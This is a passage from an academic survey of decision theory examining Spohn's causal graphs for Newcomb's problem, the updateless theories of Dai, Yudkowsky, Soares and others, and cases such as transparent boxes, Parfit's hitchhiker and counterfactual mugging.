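Spohn ignores the order of events because, in his view, it makes no difference to the causal structure. Suppose two scientists each pay a reward if a scan shows the agent has decided to drink the toxin. Both scan the agent before midnight, but one processes her scan before the agent drinks and the other processes hers a day later. Neither result depends on the drinking. If the arrows followed the order of events, the reduction would cut the arrow between drinking and the early result but keep the one between drinking and the late result. The agent would then have a reason to drink for the second scientist's money but not for the first's. Spohn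 thinks the two rewards deserve the same treatment, so he concludes that both arrows must start from the act.

They do deserve the same treatment, but a two-boxer can provide it another way, by cutting the arrow from the decision to the act *before* deleting the decision. The act then has no connection with either scan, and deleting the decision creates no new arrow. In Newcomb's problem, this order leads back to the ordinary graph and to taking both boxes. It is also the normal way to calculate the effect of intervening on an act, since the intervention replaces the act's usual cause.

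Spohn says his arrows are the only adequate way to retain the information about the common cause. But a two-boxer thinks an agent should leave this information out when she evaluates an act. They disagree about whether to delete the decision before or after cutting its influence on the act, and arguments about timing cannot settle that.

There is some reason to doubt that cutting first describes a choice. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines that random electromagnetic fluctuations sometimes determine which boxes an agent takes. These fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense, because they break the connection between her act and its usual causes. But she does not control them, and they don't respond to her beliefs and desires. Schwarz concludes that it would be wrong, in such a case, to evaluate her options by what would happen under such interventions. Likewise, an agent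 who is making up her mind may not want to know what would happen if something other than her decision moved her hand.

However, this is a problem for one formulation of CDT and does not show that the agent should evaluate her decision. If she does evaluate it, she can set the decision node directly in the reflexive graph and get the same values without reduction. The truncated reduction therefore gives the correct result for someone who already agrees that she is choosing between decisions, but it gives a two-boxer who thinks she is choosing between acts no independent reason to change her mind.

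### The act the agent will not choose

The self-knowledge condition can leave the reduced model without a probability it needs. If the agent is certain that she has decided on one box and that she always acts on her decisions, her probability of taking both boxes is zero. The probability of a full box given that she takes both, which is 1% in the calculation above, is then undefined.

Allowing for accidents does not help. Suppose there is a small chance she will take both boxes by mistake. Since she is certain of her decision, a mistake would give her no new evidence about the prediction, and box B still has a 99% chance of being full. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, as in the tickle defence.

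*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) states that a common cause can explain why a person's *own* probabilities connect her choice with her circumstances only if she is uncertain about that cause before she chooses. An agent who already knows her decision is not uncertain about it, so the decision cannot be that common cause.

Spohn meets the requirement by having the agent set her certainty aside. He obtains the reduced model by removing the probability of 1 for her present decision situation and everything that follows from it, including the probabilities of her acts. This should leave the probability of each prediction given each act. He gives no formula for this step, but one can reconstruct it. Let q be a stand-in probability that she has decided on one box. If acts always match decisions, the figures of 99% and 1% are the same for every q between 0 and 1, so she can use any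 of these values.

If she sometimes slips, the value of q does matter. Suppose that 1% of acts fail to match the decision:

| Stand-in probability of having decided on one box | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $980,200 | $20,800 |
| 99% | $989,900 | $501,000 |
| 100% | $990,000 | $991,000 |

One-boxing has the higher value unless the agent's doubt is below about 1 in 100,000. Her exact degree of doubt is therefore unimportant, but she must have some, or reason as though she did. Spohn avoids the question of slips by assigning probability zero to an act in any decision situation where it is irrational.

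Spohn argues that the agent's certainty can be set aside because it plays no part in determining which act is best. In Newcomb's problem this is hard to accept as it stands, since an agent who used her certainty would take both boxes, as the last row of the table shows. But Spohn can reply that someone who is still deciding should not treat the answer as given. TDT involves a similar step, when an agent who can foresee her output still asks what would follow from a different one. Spohn's agent has an easier task, because it is logically possible for her to have had other beliefs and desires.

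### Whether the result is still causal decision theory

In the reduced model, the agent uses the act as evidence for an event that the act does not influence. Spohn admits that this makes him look like a defender of EDT. He replies that two-boxing cannot define CDT, since Eells's theory also implies two-boxing and philosophers classify it as a version of EDT. He regards his whole account as causal because the reflexive model contains only ordinary causal arrows.

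Whether Spohn is right depends partly on which model CDT is applied to. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) describes an agent as following CDT if she chooses the act with the highest expected utility under an intervention, calculated in her own subjective model. By this definition, Spohn's agent follows CDT if her model is the reduced graph, where intervening on the act affects the prediction, but not if it is the reflexive graph, where intervening has no such effect. According to Spohn, both graphs represent the same situation.

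Sjölander has a reason to prefer the larger graph, because he requires a model to include every common cause of any two variables in it. Barnett imposes a similar condition, called *sufficiency*, on the graphs that agents use to make decisions. Spohn's reduced graph violates sufficiency by leaving out the decision. Spohn thinks only a graph of everything would be certain to contain all the common causes, and nobody could use such a graph. This is a good reason to tolerate gaps we do not know about, but a weaker reason to calculate with a graph from which we have just removed a known common cause.

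Lewis's version of CDT uses causal hypotheses instead of interventions. As Schwarz describes it, the hypotheses are that box B is empty and that it holds the million, and taking both boxes is better under each. To get Spohn's result from this method, an agent would have to treat her decisions as the options. The hypotheses would then be about how the prediction depends on her decision, and deciding to take one box would have the higher expected utility.

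The theory is causal in its account of what leads to what, but it departs from standard CDT in what it evaluates. Spohn could have said openly that agents should choose between decisions by their causal effects. That would be a causal theory by any ordinary standard, and it would not need the shadow arrow, but it would no longer seem to follow from the rule that two-boxers already accept.

### Poellinger's alternative

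Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, replies directly to Spohn and also argues for one-boxing. He uses "causal knowledge patterns", which are causal graphs with added links, called "epistemic contours", for knowledge that is not about causes. He claims that this argument for one-boxing is more intuitive than Spohn's and closer to Nozick's story.

The framework comes from Poellinger's dissertation, *Concrete Causation* (2012), which argues for treating causation as part of how people organize their knowledge. If causal arrows already represent how an agent orders what she knows, the same diagram can naturally hold other things she knows. In Newcomb's problem, she knows that the prediction is about her act and is very likely to match it. Poellinger therefore asks how to analyse the notion of a prediction and how the decision-maker conceives of her situation.

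Nozick's story includes a reliable prediction but no early decision, so an account based on the prediction could avoid relying on an early decision, which Spohn called the weak part of his own account. It would have to explain why a non-causal link should guide a choice. In the chewing-gum case, the agent also knows that her act is connected to an earlier state, but she should ignore that connection. Spohn has a rule for telling the two cases apart, and Yudkowsky needs one for his computation nodes.

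### A decision that takes time

In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) accept Spohn's graph with what they call a friendly amendment. They find it artificial to place the decision at a single moment before the prediction. In their view, a decision is a process that begins when the predictor interviews the agent and ends when she takes one box or two. Spohn's common cause is the first stage of this process. The agent can therefore change her mind several times after the interview, and the predictor can still foresee the outcome from early signs.

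Viger and colleagues compare the process to a golf swing. The ball has already left the club when the golfer follows through, so the follow-through cannot affect its flight. But a golfer who plans to stop her swing as soon as she hits the ball will hit it badly, because people cannot perform the two parts of a swing separately. Similarly, they argue, an agent who will not follow through by taking one box will not make the right impression on the predictor. They hold that the agent's rationality connects the stages, and they understand rationality as the coherence of her beliefs, desires and intentions over time.

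They accept that taking both boxes is rational for someone who did not go through the whole process. If the agent falls ill after the interview and a friend takes her place, the friend should take both, because the prediction was not about the friend. They say the standard argument for two-boxing treats every player as though she were the friend.

The amendment makes Spohn's account of timing more natural, but it makes the reduction harder. If the process has an early stage and a late one, the obvious graph is this:

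```
early stage --> prediction --> payoff
early stage --> late stage --> act --> payoff
```

For an agent deliberating in front of the boxes, the decision node is the late stage. The early stage then plays the same role as the unknown factor in Eells's graph, and under Spohn's own procedure she should take both boxes. Viger and colleagues avoid this result by insisting that the process is a unit and that any division is artificial. The comparison with golf supports them if an agent cannot depart from the early stage without having been different from the beginning. But they also say that she may change her mind after the interview, which suggests that she could decide the late stage separately. They answer that the predictor would foresee this too. That explains why people who change their minds usually find the box empty, but Eells's graph explains it equally well.

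### More than one decision

To complete his theory, Spohn needs a rule that determines which acts are rational in each possible decision situation. If the agent has only one decision to make, she can maximize expected utility in the reduced model. Spohn writes of the correct rule for an agent who will make more decisions later, "I don't know, and I think nobody knows."

Spohn does describe how such a rule might work. The agent starts with her last decision, where the ordinary rule applies because she has nothing left to decide afterwards. She then works backwards, treating what she would do later as something she can predict. Decision theorists call this *sophisticated choice*. For example, a woman who wants only one drink but knows that after the first she will want several more might stay at home. A *resolute* chooser would go out, have one drink and leave because that was her plan. Spohn's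 procedure has elements of both, since it allows an agent to settle several acts in a single decision. The hard cases are those in which the agent learns something, forgets something or comes to want different things between decisions.

Spohn says that the missing rule does not affect his treatment of Newcomb's problem or the toxin puzzle, because each of his models has one decision and one act. This is correct as long as the agent does not expect to reconsider, and by Spohn's standard an agent who expects to reconsider has not yet decided.

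In the hundred-day version of Newcomb's problem, the agent acts a hundred times and, unless she settles all the acts at once, makes a hundred decisions. Spohn's argument for one-boxing every day works backwards from the last day, so it depends on the procedure he sketches being correct. If the agent settles all the acts at once, she is choosing a plan for the whole game, and she then needs a reason to keep to it each day.

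## Choosing a policy without updating

A plan for all hundred days of Newcomb's game is a simple policy, since it settles in advance what the agent will do each day. In updateless decision theories, the agent evaluates policies in every problem, even when she has only one choice to make and has already learned something about her situation. She finds the policy with the highest expected utility by her prior probabilities, the ones she held before making any observation. She then does what that policy prescribes for the observation she has made.

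### Dai's proposal

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an artificial agent's decision algorithm. The algorithm, S, receives an input X, which contains all the agent's memories and sensory data, and must return an output. Its programmer has given it a list of programs that might describe the world, a probability for each program, and a utility for every way those programs could run. Some of the programs call S as a subroutine. For each possible output, S estimates how the programs would run if it returned that output on input X, then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

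S never uses X to revise the probabilities of the programs. If a program never calls S with input X and does not otherwise depend on how S responds to X, it runs the same way whatever S returns. It adds the same amount to the value of every output, so S can ignore it.

One of Dai's examples shows that such an agent still learns from evidence. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. The agent draws them one at a time and states beforehand the probability that the next ball is red. Her score for each draw is the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability she gave to the colour that appears. Let p be her answer when she has drawn one ball and it was red. By the prior probabilities, the chance of red followed by red is 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9, and the chance of red followed by white is 1/2 × 5/9 = 5/18. Her choice of p therefore contributes this much to her expected score:

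2/9 × log p + 5/18 × log(1 − p)

The sum is highest when p is 4/9. She would reach the same answer by updating, because updating would double both weights, which does not move the maximum. If she answers this way on every draw, she scores about −7.98 over the ten draws, whatever their order. If she answered one half every time, she would score −10.

Soares and Fallenstein note that the best policy is usually to condition on what one observes. An agent who chooses policies can always adopt that one, but always conditioning on her observations would sometimes prevent her from following the best policy. The two methods can lead to different choices when her response to one observation affects how likely that observation is, or what happens if she observes something else. Her response can have these effects if a predictor foresees it.

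Dai's original algorithm chooses an output only for the input it has received. A comment below the post suggests a more ambitious rule. The algorithm should imagine the table that its creator would have written with unlimited time, listing the best output for every possible input, and return the entry for the input it received. A follow-up post in February 2010 was titled "Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)". The whole table might matter if, for example, two machines run S, one receives the input "1" and the other "2", and both win a prize only if their outputs differ. S cannot find the best output for "1" without knowing what it would return for "2", and vice versa. Choosing a table that assigns A to "1" and B to "2" solves the problem.

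Neither version avoids the difficulty about counterpossibles, which Dai leaves to an unspecified "mathematical intuition".

### The two updateless rules

Dai combined two ideas, since S both declines to update and treats its choice as the output of a computation, as TDT does. CDT and EDT can take over the first idea without the second. Let o be what the agent has observed, π a policy, and π(o) the act that π prescribes after o. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing that bears on the contents of box B, so the formulas for CDT and EDT could leave o out. With o included, they are:

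EDT: V(a) = Σ P(x | a, o) × u(x)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(x | do(a), o) × u(x)

The updateless versions replace the act with a policy and drop the observation:

Updateless EDT: V(π) = Σ P(x | π) × u(x)

Updateless CDT: U(π) = Σ P(x | do(π)) × u(x)

The agent finds the policy π with the highest value and then performs π(o), the act that π assigns to her observation o, so her observation matters only at this last step. If she could observe either of two things and has two acts available, she compares four policies.

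These formulas make two changes at once, and each can have effects of its own. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a case in which only the move from acts to policies matters. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The utility of each piece equals its size. If Eve accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, at a cost of 10. No single piece can make the difference between a finite number and an infinite one, so whatever she does about the others, accepting this piece leaves her better off. An Eve who follows CDT or EDT accepts every piece and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. The policy of accepting the first hundred pieces and no more is worth almost 1. Updating plays no part here, because the offers tell Eve nothing she did not already know. (No policy is strictly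 best, since stopping one piece later is always slightly better. Meacham allows an agent in this position to choose any option close enough to the upper limit.)

Declining to update makes little sense for an agent who still evaluates single acts. In the urn problem, she would say "one half" before every draw, even when all the red balls were gone. But an agent choosing a policy can ignore what she has observed, because the policy includes a response to each possible observation.

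### Graphs with a node for the decision rule

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give the policy a place in the causal graph. In a *mechanised* graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of the agent's act is her *decision rule*. When she has only one decision to make, her decision rule and her policy are the same thing. Their graph of Newcomb's problem, without the mechanism for the payoff, is:

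```
decision rule --> act --> payoff
decision rule --> predictor's rule --> prediction --> payoff
```

The rule the predictor uses to make its prediction depends on the agent's decision rule, because the predictor has studied how the agent decides.

CDT intervenes on the act, and EDT conditions on it. Updateless CDT intervenes on the decision rule, and updateless EDT conditions on it. Since the prediction depends on the rule, both updateless theories recommend one-boxing, with the same expected values as EDT and TDT.

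MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent who wants to act as she would have committed herself to act must evaluate rules instead of acts and must also not condition on her observations. They prefer the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection" because, they write, it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which the first change makes a difference without the second. This is plausible for EDT, since an act and the rule behind it are evidence for each other, but Newcomb's problem is a counterexample for CDT. The agent has no observation to ignore, yet in their comparison CDT takes both boxes and updateless CDT takes one. The difference comes entirely from intervening on the rule instead of the act. Not updating matters when the agent has seen something informative, such as the contents of box B.

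The graph can also represent more than one kind of dependence. Suppose two agents run the same source code. In a *physical* graph, intervening on one agent's rule changes what the code has produced in her own machine and doesn't affect the other agent. In what MacDermott and colleagues call a *logical-causal* graph, the intervention changes the code's output wherever it runs. Updateless CDT uses the physical graph, and FDT uses the logical-causal one.

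### The places of TDT and FDT

In the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares give for FDT, the agent intervenes on the output of her decision function for the input she has received. Let Cₒ be that output when the input is o. The formula is then:

FDT: F(a) = Σ P(x | do(Cₒ = a)) × u(x)

TDT has do(C = a), s in the same position, where s is what the agent knows about her starting state. FDT does not condition on s. A CDT agent who learns o′ instead of o conditions on o′, whereas an FDT agent keeps the same probabilities and intervenes on a different node, the output for o′. She uses her observation to identify which output she is choosing, but not to rule out possible worlds.

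This version of FDT still selects one output at a time, like Dai's original algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy. They say this makes a difference in certain problems with several agents, though not in the problems they discuss. MacDermott and colleagues also treat FDT as choosing a whole policy. All these versions agree with CDT and EDT whenever the act causes every correlation between itself and other events, apart from its link to the decision function.

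MacDermott and colleagues' table doesn't include TDT, but they describe an "updateful" form of FDT, which uses logical dependence and conditions on observations. They believe that nobody had proposed such a theory before, although they see a resemblance to Spohn's. TDT, as Yudkowsky presented it in 2010, is at least very close to updateful FDT, because the agent conditions on what she knows and then intervenes on the output of her computation. One technical difference is that updateful FDT intervenes on the act and needs an arrow from the act back to the decision rule, whereas TDT intervenes on a node from which the act and the prediction both follow.

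| Theory | What the agent evaluates | Does she update? | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Act | Yes | Conditional probability |
| CDT | Act | Yes | Physical causation |
| TDT | Output of her computation | Yes, on her starting state | Causal and computational |
| Updateless EDT | Policy | No | Conditional probability |
| Updateless CDT | Policy | No | Physical causation |
| FDT | Output for the present input, or policy | No | Causal and computational |

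The entry for TDT depends on how much the starting state includes. TDT updates as fully as CDT if that state contains everything the agent has seen, but comes closer to FDT if it contains only her desires and her understanding of the problem.

MacDermott and colleagues think Dai intended his theory to be an evidential theory about computations, but they group it with FDT because the two seem to rely on the same notion of dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention an evidential form of FDT, in which the agent conditions on the output of its decision function instead of intervening on it. They do not adopt it, because nobody has defined probabilities conditional on a false statement about what a function returns.

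The theories also differ in how an agent could find out the probabilities she needs. According to MacDermott and colleagues, for EDT she could watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they did and received. For CDT, she would need an experiment that assigns acts at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. For updateless CDT, she would need one that assigns decision rules at random. Nobody knows of a suitable experiment for FDT, so MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as a practical substitute. It needs only observations and seems to disagree with FDT only in disputed cases such as the one about the gene.

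### The date of the policy

An updateless CDT agent takes one box in the mechanised graph because an arrow leads from the decision rule to the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues include this arrow because they hold that an accurate prediction always depends on the agent's rule, not on her act. But if the arrow represents physical causation, the rule must already exist when the predictor examines the agent.

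If the agent instead adopts a policy while standing in front of the boxes, her adopting it can affect only what comes later. The policy of taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than the policy of taking one, just as the act of taking both is under CDT. So to choose the policy whose adoption has the best causal consequences, an agent must know when she is supposed to adopt it.

Soares and Fallenstein ask what a CDT agent would do if she could rewrite her own program at some time t. She would adopt the policy with the best causal consequences from t onwards. She would then do well in problems where the prediction begins after t, but she would still treat any earlier prediction as fixed. They regard updateless CDT as essentially the policy that such an agent would choose, which would mean it one-boxes only if the prediction comes late enough. Even rewriting her program at the moment of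 her creation may be too late, because someone with her original program can make predictions from it. Meacham similarly argues that a causal decision theorist who could bind herself to any future course of action would still take both boxes if the predictor had made the prediction before she was born.

In Andy's case, what updateless CDT recommends depends on the date assigned to his policy. If his policy is the state that the experimenters copied at 7 a.m., a different policy would have produced a different copy, and updateless CDT recommends taking one box. If his policy is what that state later leads him to settle on, the copy settles on its own policy separately, and updateless CDT recommends taking both. For two agents who run the same source code, MacDermott and colleagues use a physical graph in which each policy is settled separately, which is why updateless CDT recommends one-boxing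 in their version of Newcomb's problem but not cooperating with a twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If a predictor works by making a twin, updateless CDT could recommend either one-boxing or two-boxing.

### Barnett's policy-based theory

Barnett answers the question of timing explicitly. His *policy-based causal decision theory* evaluates an act by the causal consequences of being the kind of agent who performs it:

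B(a) = Σ P(x | do(policy = πₐ)) × u(x)

Here πₐ means "be the kind of agent who takes act a in this problem", and P is the agent's current credences. The formula assumes that the act always matches the policy. Barnett's agent still chooses an act, but she starts the calculation from the policy behind it, whereas a CDT agent starts from the act itself.

On his account, the policy node represents the earliest physical thing that faithfully carries out the agent's decision procedure. For an artificial agent, this is the original source code, even if it began as notes on a napkin, provided a causal chain connects the notes to the machine. For a human, it is some collection of neurons. Because the thing must *carry out* the procedure, the policy can't be traced back indefinitely through earlier causes. In a deterministic universe, the initial state settles what the agent will do, but it does not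 carry out her decision procedure. An agent's policy also does not include the programmer who wrote her code.

Barnett illustrates the rule with a professor and two graduate students. If the professor writes a complete algorithm on a whiteboard and each student builds a machine that follows it, that writing is both machines' policy. If she writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students happen to build the same algorithm, each machine has its own policy. The machines may behave identically in both stories, but one machine's policy causes the other's behaviour only in the first.

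Barnett replies in the same way to Soares and Fallenstein about predictors who work from the original program. He identifies the policy with that program, so any copy a predictor makes is an effect of the policy. He finds it incoherent to assume that the original code reflects the agent's decision and then deny that she has any influence over that code. A two-boxer will answer that reflecting a decision is not the same as being an effect of it, and that nothing the agent does today can alter code written years ago. Barnett needs the further claim, which he makes openly, that in choosing to take one box, an agent also chooses to *have been* the kind of agent who does. Spohn relied on something similar when he suggested that an agent in front of the boxes can discover that she had already decided.

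Barnett arrived at his theory independently but believes it is equivalent to Spohn's. Both theories explain the match between act and prediction by an earlier physical cause, which Barnett and Spohn think the agent controls. Barnett considers his version clearer because it is obvious which act goes with which policy, whereas Spohn's decision node has whole states of belief and desire as its values and needs a decision rule that Spohn only sketches. But Barnett says the theories may differ when an agent makes an informative observation after her policy is in place, because it is unclear from Spohn's paper what Spohn would recommend.

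There is another reason to doubt the equivalence. Suppose again that Andy has never thought about Newcomb's problem before 8 a.m. The program the experimenters copied at 7 a.m. already carried out his decision procedure, so on Barnett's theory he should take one box. Spohn's theory implies the same only if a procedure that would lead to a decision already counts as a decision.

Soares and Fallenstein credit Spohn, along with Yudkowsky, with discovering that an agent should choose the logical output of her algorithm, but his graphs contain only a physical state of mind and no such output. MacDermott and colleagues compare his theory with updateful FDT. They are right about updating, because Spohn's agent decides on the basis of everything she believes at the time of her decision, but they too overlook the absence of a logical output. Their table has no place for Spohn's theory, which combines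 physical causation and ordinary updating with a choice made one step before the act. In the table, a causal theory that chooses a rule instead of an act must also stop updating.

### Which prior to use

An updateless agent needs probabilities that do not take her observations into account, and it is not obvious where she should get them. In Dai's proposal, the programmer writes them into S. In the comment about the lookup table, the agent likewise does what her creator would have judged best when writing the code. Dai also allows the probabilities to be treated as weights that express how much the agent cares about what happens in each possible world, in which case they need not be estimates of anything. He recommends that a general theory assign weights to every mathematical structure, in case all of them exist.

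Human beings have no programmer, and Meacham's theory is more general. In his *cohesive* decision theory, the agent chooses a *comprehensive strategy*, which assigns an act to every decision problem she could face. A decision problem consists of her current credences, her utilities and the acts available to her, so what she has observed still affects which act the strategy assigns. But she evaluates the strategy itself by her initial credences. As Barnett restates the formula, the value of a strategy π is:

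M(π) = Σᵢ P(Iᵢ) × Σₓ Iᵢ(x : π) × u(x)

Each Iᵢ is a possible initial credence function, and P(Iᵢ) is her present credence that it was hers. She calculates the expected utility of the strategy under each candidate and averages the results. The colon is a deliberate placeholder. Replacing it with ordinary conditional probability gives a form of updateless EDT, and replacing it with a causal measure gives a form of updateless CDT.

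Meacham suggests that the initial credences be *ur-priors*, the credences an agent ought to have if she had no evidence. Some philosophers think that rationality permits only one set of ur-priors, and others think that different people may start from different ones. If different people may, two agents with the same evidence, desires and current credences could have reason to act differently because of assumptions that neither still holds.

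An unhelpful prior can also remove the advantage of not updating. In one of Meacham's variants of Newcomb's problem, the agent is certain from the start about what the boxes contain. Suppose she is certain that the million is missing. By her prior, one-boxing is worth nothing and two-boxing is worth $1,000, so she takes both boxes even if she can bind herself to any policy. Meacham does not count this against EDT, since the agent never had reason to expect that one-boxing would make her rich.

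Barnett objects to ur-priors on more general grounds. Following the philosopher Preston Greene, he argues that a one-boxer reasons from a time before the prediction, not from a state of less evidence. An agent who discards what she knows loses information relevant to her problem. He is right about the ordinary Newcomb's problem, because one-boxing there requires choosing a policy early but doesn't require any particular view about updating.

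Barnett's preference for current credences works well in an example about a gym. Membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, but she gets a $100 discount if she preregistered last year. She cannot remember whether she did, and assigns a probability of p to having done so. The expected value of joining is therefore p × $50 − (1 − p) × $50, so she should join only if p is above one half. The best plan originally was to preregister and then join, but that is no reason to join now if she probably didn't preregister. His theory gives the sensible answer because it leaves the past act out of the policy and uses her present estimate of p.

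Elsewhere, however, Barnett holds that an agent should not condition on anything she observes *after* the time of the policy node. She should treat such facts as still up to chance, even if she knows how they turned out. If her policy is her original source code, everything she has observed came later, so her "current" credences become very similar to Meacham's initial ones. This also creates a problem for the gym example. Suppose that the original program gave a 90% chance to her preregistering, and that she has since found evidence that lowers this to 20%. Joining loses $30 on average by her present estimate but gains $40 by the original one, and Barnett tells her not to use the evidence that lowered the estimate.

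## Acting after an observation, and whether to keep to the best policy

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, an agent learns nothing about the contents of box B before she chooses, so it makes no difference whether she updates on her observations. In other problems she first sees how things have turned out, and the best policy may require her to give up money even though she already knows that doing so will bring her nothing. Philosophers and contributors to LessWrong have tested decision theories on three such problems: Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging.

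### Two transparent boxes

Suppose that the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The predictor is right 99% of the time. There are two possible responses to a full box and two to an empty one, which makes four policies:

| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | Chance that box B is full | Expected value in advance |
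|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | Take both | 99% | $990,010 |
| Take only box B | Take only box B | 99% | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 1% | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only box B | 1% | $10,010 |

The best policy has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000. Under updateless EDT, an agent who sees a million dollars in box B should therefore leave the $1,000 next to it. The same is true under updateless CDT if her policy was in place before the prediction. If she adopts a policy only afterwards, it cannot affect what is in the box, so updateless CDT recommends taking both boxes whether or not she sees the million.

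Ordinary CDT and EDT both recommend taking the $1,000. EDT favours one-boxing in the original problem because the act is evidence about box B, but an agent who can see into the box does not need that evidence.

Yudkowsky quotes a similar experiment that Gibbard and Harper described in 1978. Each subject opens box B first and then decides whether to take the thousand as well. Out of a million subjects, 10,000 find a million dollars, and only 100 of those also take the thousand. The others explain that if they were the sort of person who would take it, they wouldn't be millionaires. Gibbard and Harper judged these people irrational by the standards of both CDT and EDT.

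The best policy depends on what the predictor responds to. In a 2009 post on LessWrong, Yudkowsky mentions a variant from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, in which the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to take one box *whether it is full or empty*. A policy of taking both boxes only when box B is empty now lowers the chance of a full box to 1%, so its value falls from $990,010 to $10,990. The best policy is to take only box B in either case, which is worth $990,000. One time in a hundred, an agent who follows it will see that box B is empty, leave the $1,000 and get nothing.

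### What a TDT agent does with the observation

A TDT agent draws a graph with a node C for the output of her computation, conditions on what she knows, and then sets C to each option in turn. In the transparent problem, C is her output for the input "box B is full". Arrows lead from C to the prediction and from the prediction to the contents of the box. TDT's recommendation depends on how she treats her observation when she conditions.

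Suppose she holds the observation fixed. Box B is then full whichever output she supposes:

T(one box) = $1,000,000

T(two boxes) = $1,001,000

She takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would. Her graph still contains the computation node C, but C no longer makes a difference, because it could affect the million only through the contents of the box, which she has fixed.

Now suppose that she leaves the observation out and conditions only on her desires and her understanding of the problem. If she would take both boxes on finding box B empty, the values are those of the policies in the table:

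T(one box) = $990,010

T(two boxes) = $11,000

She leaves the $1,000.

She could also use the observation without holding it fixed. Pearl's method for working out what *would have* happened first uses the evidence to update beliefs about background conditions, then makes the intervention and recalculates everything that depends on it. Here, the full box is evidence about whether the predictor has made a mistake this time, but if she began by giving each of her possible outputs a 50% chance, the chance of a mistake stays at 1%. She then recalculates the contents for each output and gets $990,010 and $11,000 again. She can see that the box is full, but she reasons that it would probably have been empty if her computation had had a different output.

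The formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* conditions on the "rest of universe", but that phrase does not settle which of these methods to use. In his 2010 discussion of the transparent problem, Yudkowsky writes that any reflectively consistent theory, meaning one whose followers would not wish for a different theory, must pass up the thousand. He does not work through TDT's formula there. TDT can meet this standard only if its agents do not hold the full box fixed.

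### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit described a more natural case. A driver finds a stranger stranded in the desert and will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him when they arrive. She cannot lie convincingly. Once she is in town, she will have no selfish reason to pay. If she wouldn't pay for that reason, the driver can tell and leaves her behind.

In Yudkowsky's version the payment is $100 and the trip costs the driver $20 in food and petrol. A selfish driver therefore gains by taking her if the chance that she will pay is above 20%. Suppose that the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her and that the driver judges correctly 99% of the time, taking those he expects to pay and leaving the rest. The two policies then have these values in advance:

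Pay on reaching town: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $100) = $989,901

Do not pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

With these stakes, paying is the better policy even if the driver is right only slightly more than half the time. Once she is in town, though, paying just costs her $100. Under CDT, she should keep the money. She should also keep it under EDT, because she already knows about the rescue and paying is no further evidence of it. Under updateless EDT, she should pay, and the same is true under updateless CDT if her policy was in place before the driver judged her.

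For TDT, being in town plays the same part as the full box. If the agent holds her rescue fixed, paying leaves her $100 worse off, so she refuses. If she recalculates the rescue from her output, or never conditions on it, she pays. Yudkowsky's 2009 post lists the hitchhiker among the problems TDT covers, and *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists it as a problem that TDT solves and on which CDT and EDT both lose. These claims are correct only if a TDT agent does not hold the rescue fixed.

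Yudkowsky is more cautious in the 2010 paper, where he points out that a real driver responds to more than the hitchhiker's decision. Some people blush more easily than others, and some sincerely believe they will pay but are wrong. He still thinks the case matters because people read each other's faces with some success. He argues that if the way others treat us depends on our dispositions even to a degree of 0.0001, CDT gets the expected utilities slightly wrong.

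The hitchhiker needs to make a promise that others can rely on. Barnett, whose policy-based theory also avoids conditioning on certain observations, argues that this feature becomes a virtue when an agent has to give reliable assurances. If the hitchhiker's willingness to pay disappeared as soon as she saw the town, a driver who understood her could not rely on her promise.

### Counterfactual mugging

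A predictor whom the agent knows to be honest and reliable tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks her for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and he asks for the money.

Yudkowsky credits this problem to Vladimir Nesov and tells it with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. With the smaller stakes, the policies have these values before the toss:

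Pay on heads: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

Refuse on heads: $0

After heads, someone who pays loses $100 and never gains anything from her policy. This makes the policy harder to accept here than in the other two cases, where the person does benefit. Someone who leaves the thousand next to a full box has a million dollars, and a hitchhiker who pays has had his life saved.

Let h be the probability of heads that a TDT agent uses when she sets her output:

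T(pay) = (1 − h) × $10,000 − h × $100

T(refuse) = $0

Paying is worth $4,950 when h is 0.5, $1 when h is 0.99, and zero when h is about 0.9901. Once she conditions on having seen heads, h is 1 and paying is worth −$100. TDT's answer changes when she conditions, before she has intervened on anything.

Recalculating restored the earlier answer in the other two cases, but it doesn't here. The contents of box B and the hitchhiker's rescue both depend on the agent's output, so she can suppose that they would have been different. The coin doesn't depend on her output, so it remains heads whatever she supposes. A TDT agent pays only if she doesn't condition on the toss.

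This difference would explain why Yudkowsky claimed that TDT handles Parfit's hitchhiker but made no such claim for counterfactual mugging. He was sure that one should pay in the mugging, since an agent who expected many such offers would change herself into one who pays. But he wrote that he had no general theory that gave this answer, because when asked to pay, he already knows that the coin landed heads. He wanted a formal way of deciding "as if" he did not know, and could not find one. About a month later, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* mentioned that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems with their updateless theory.

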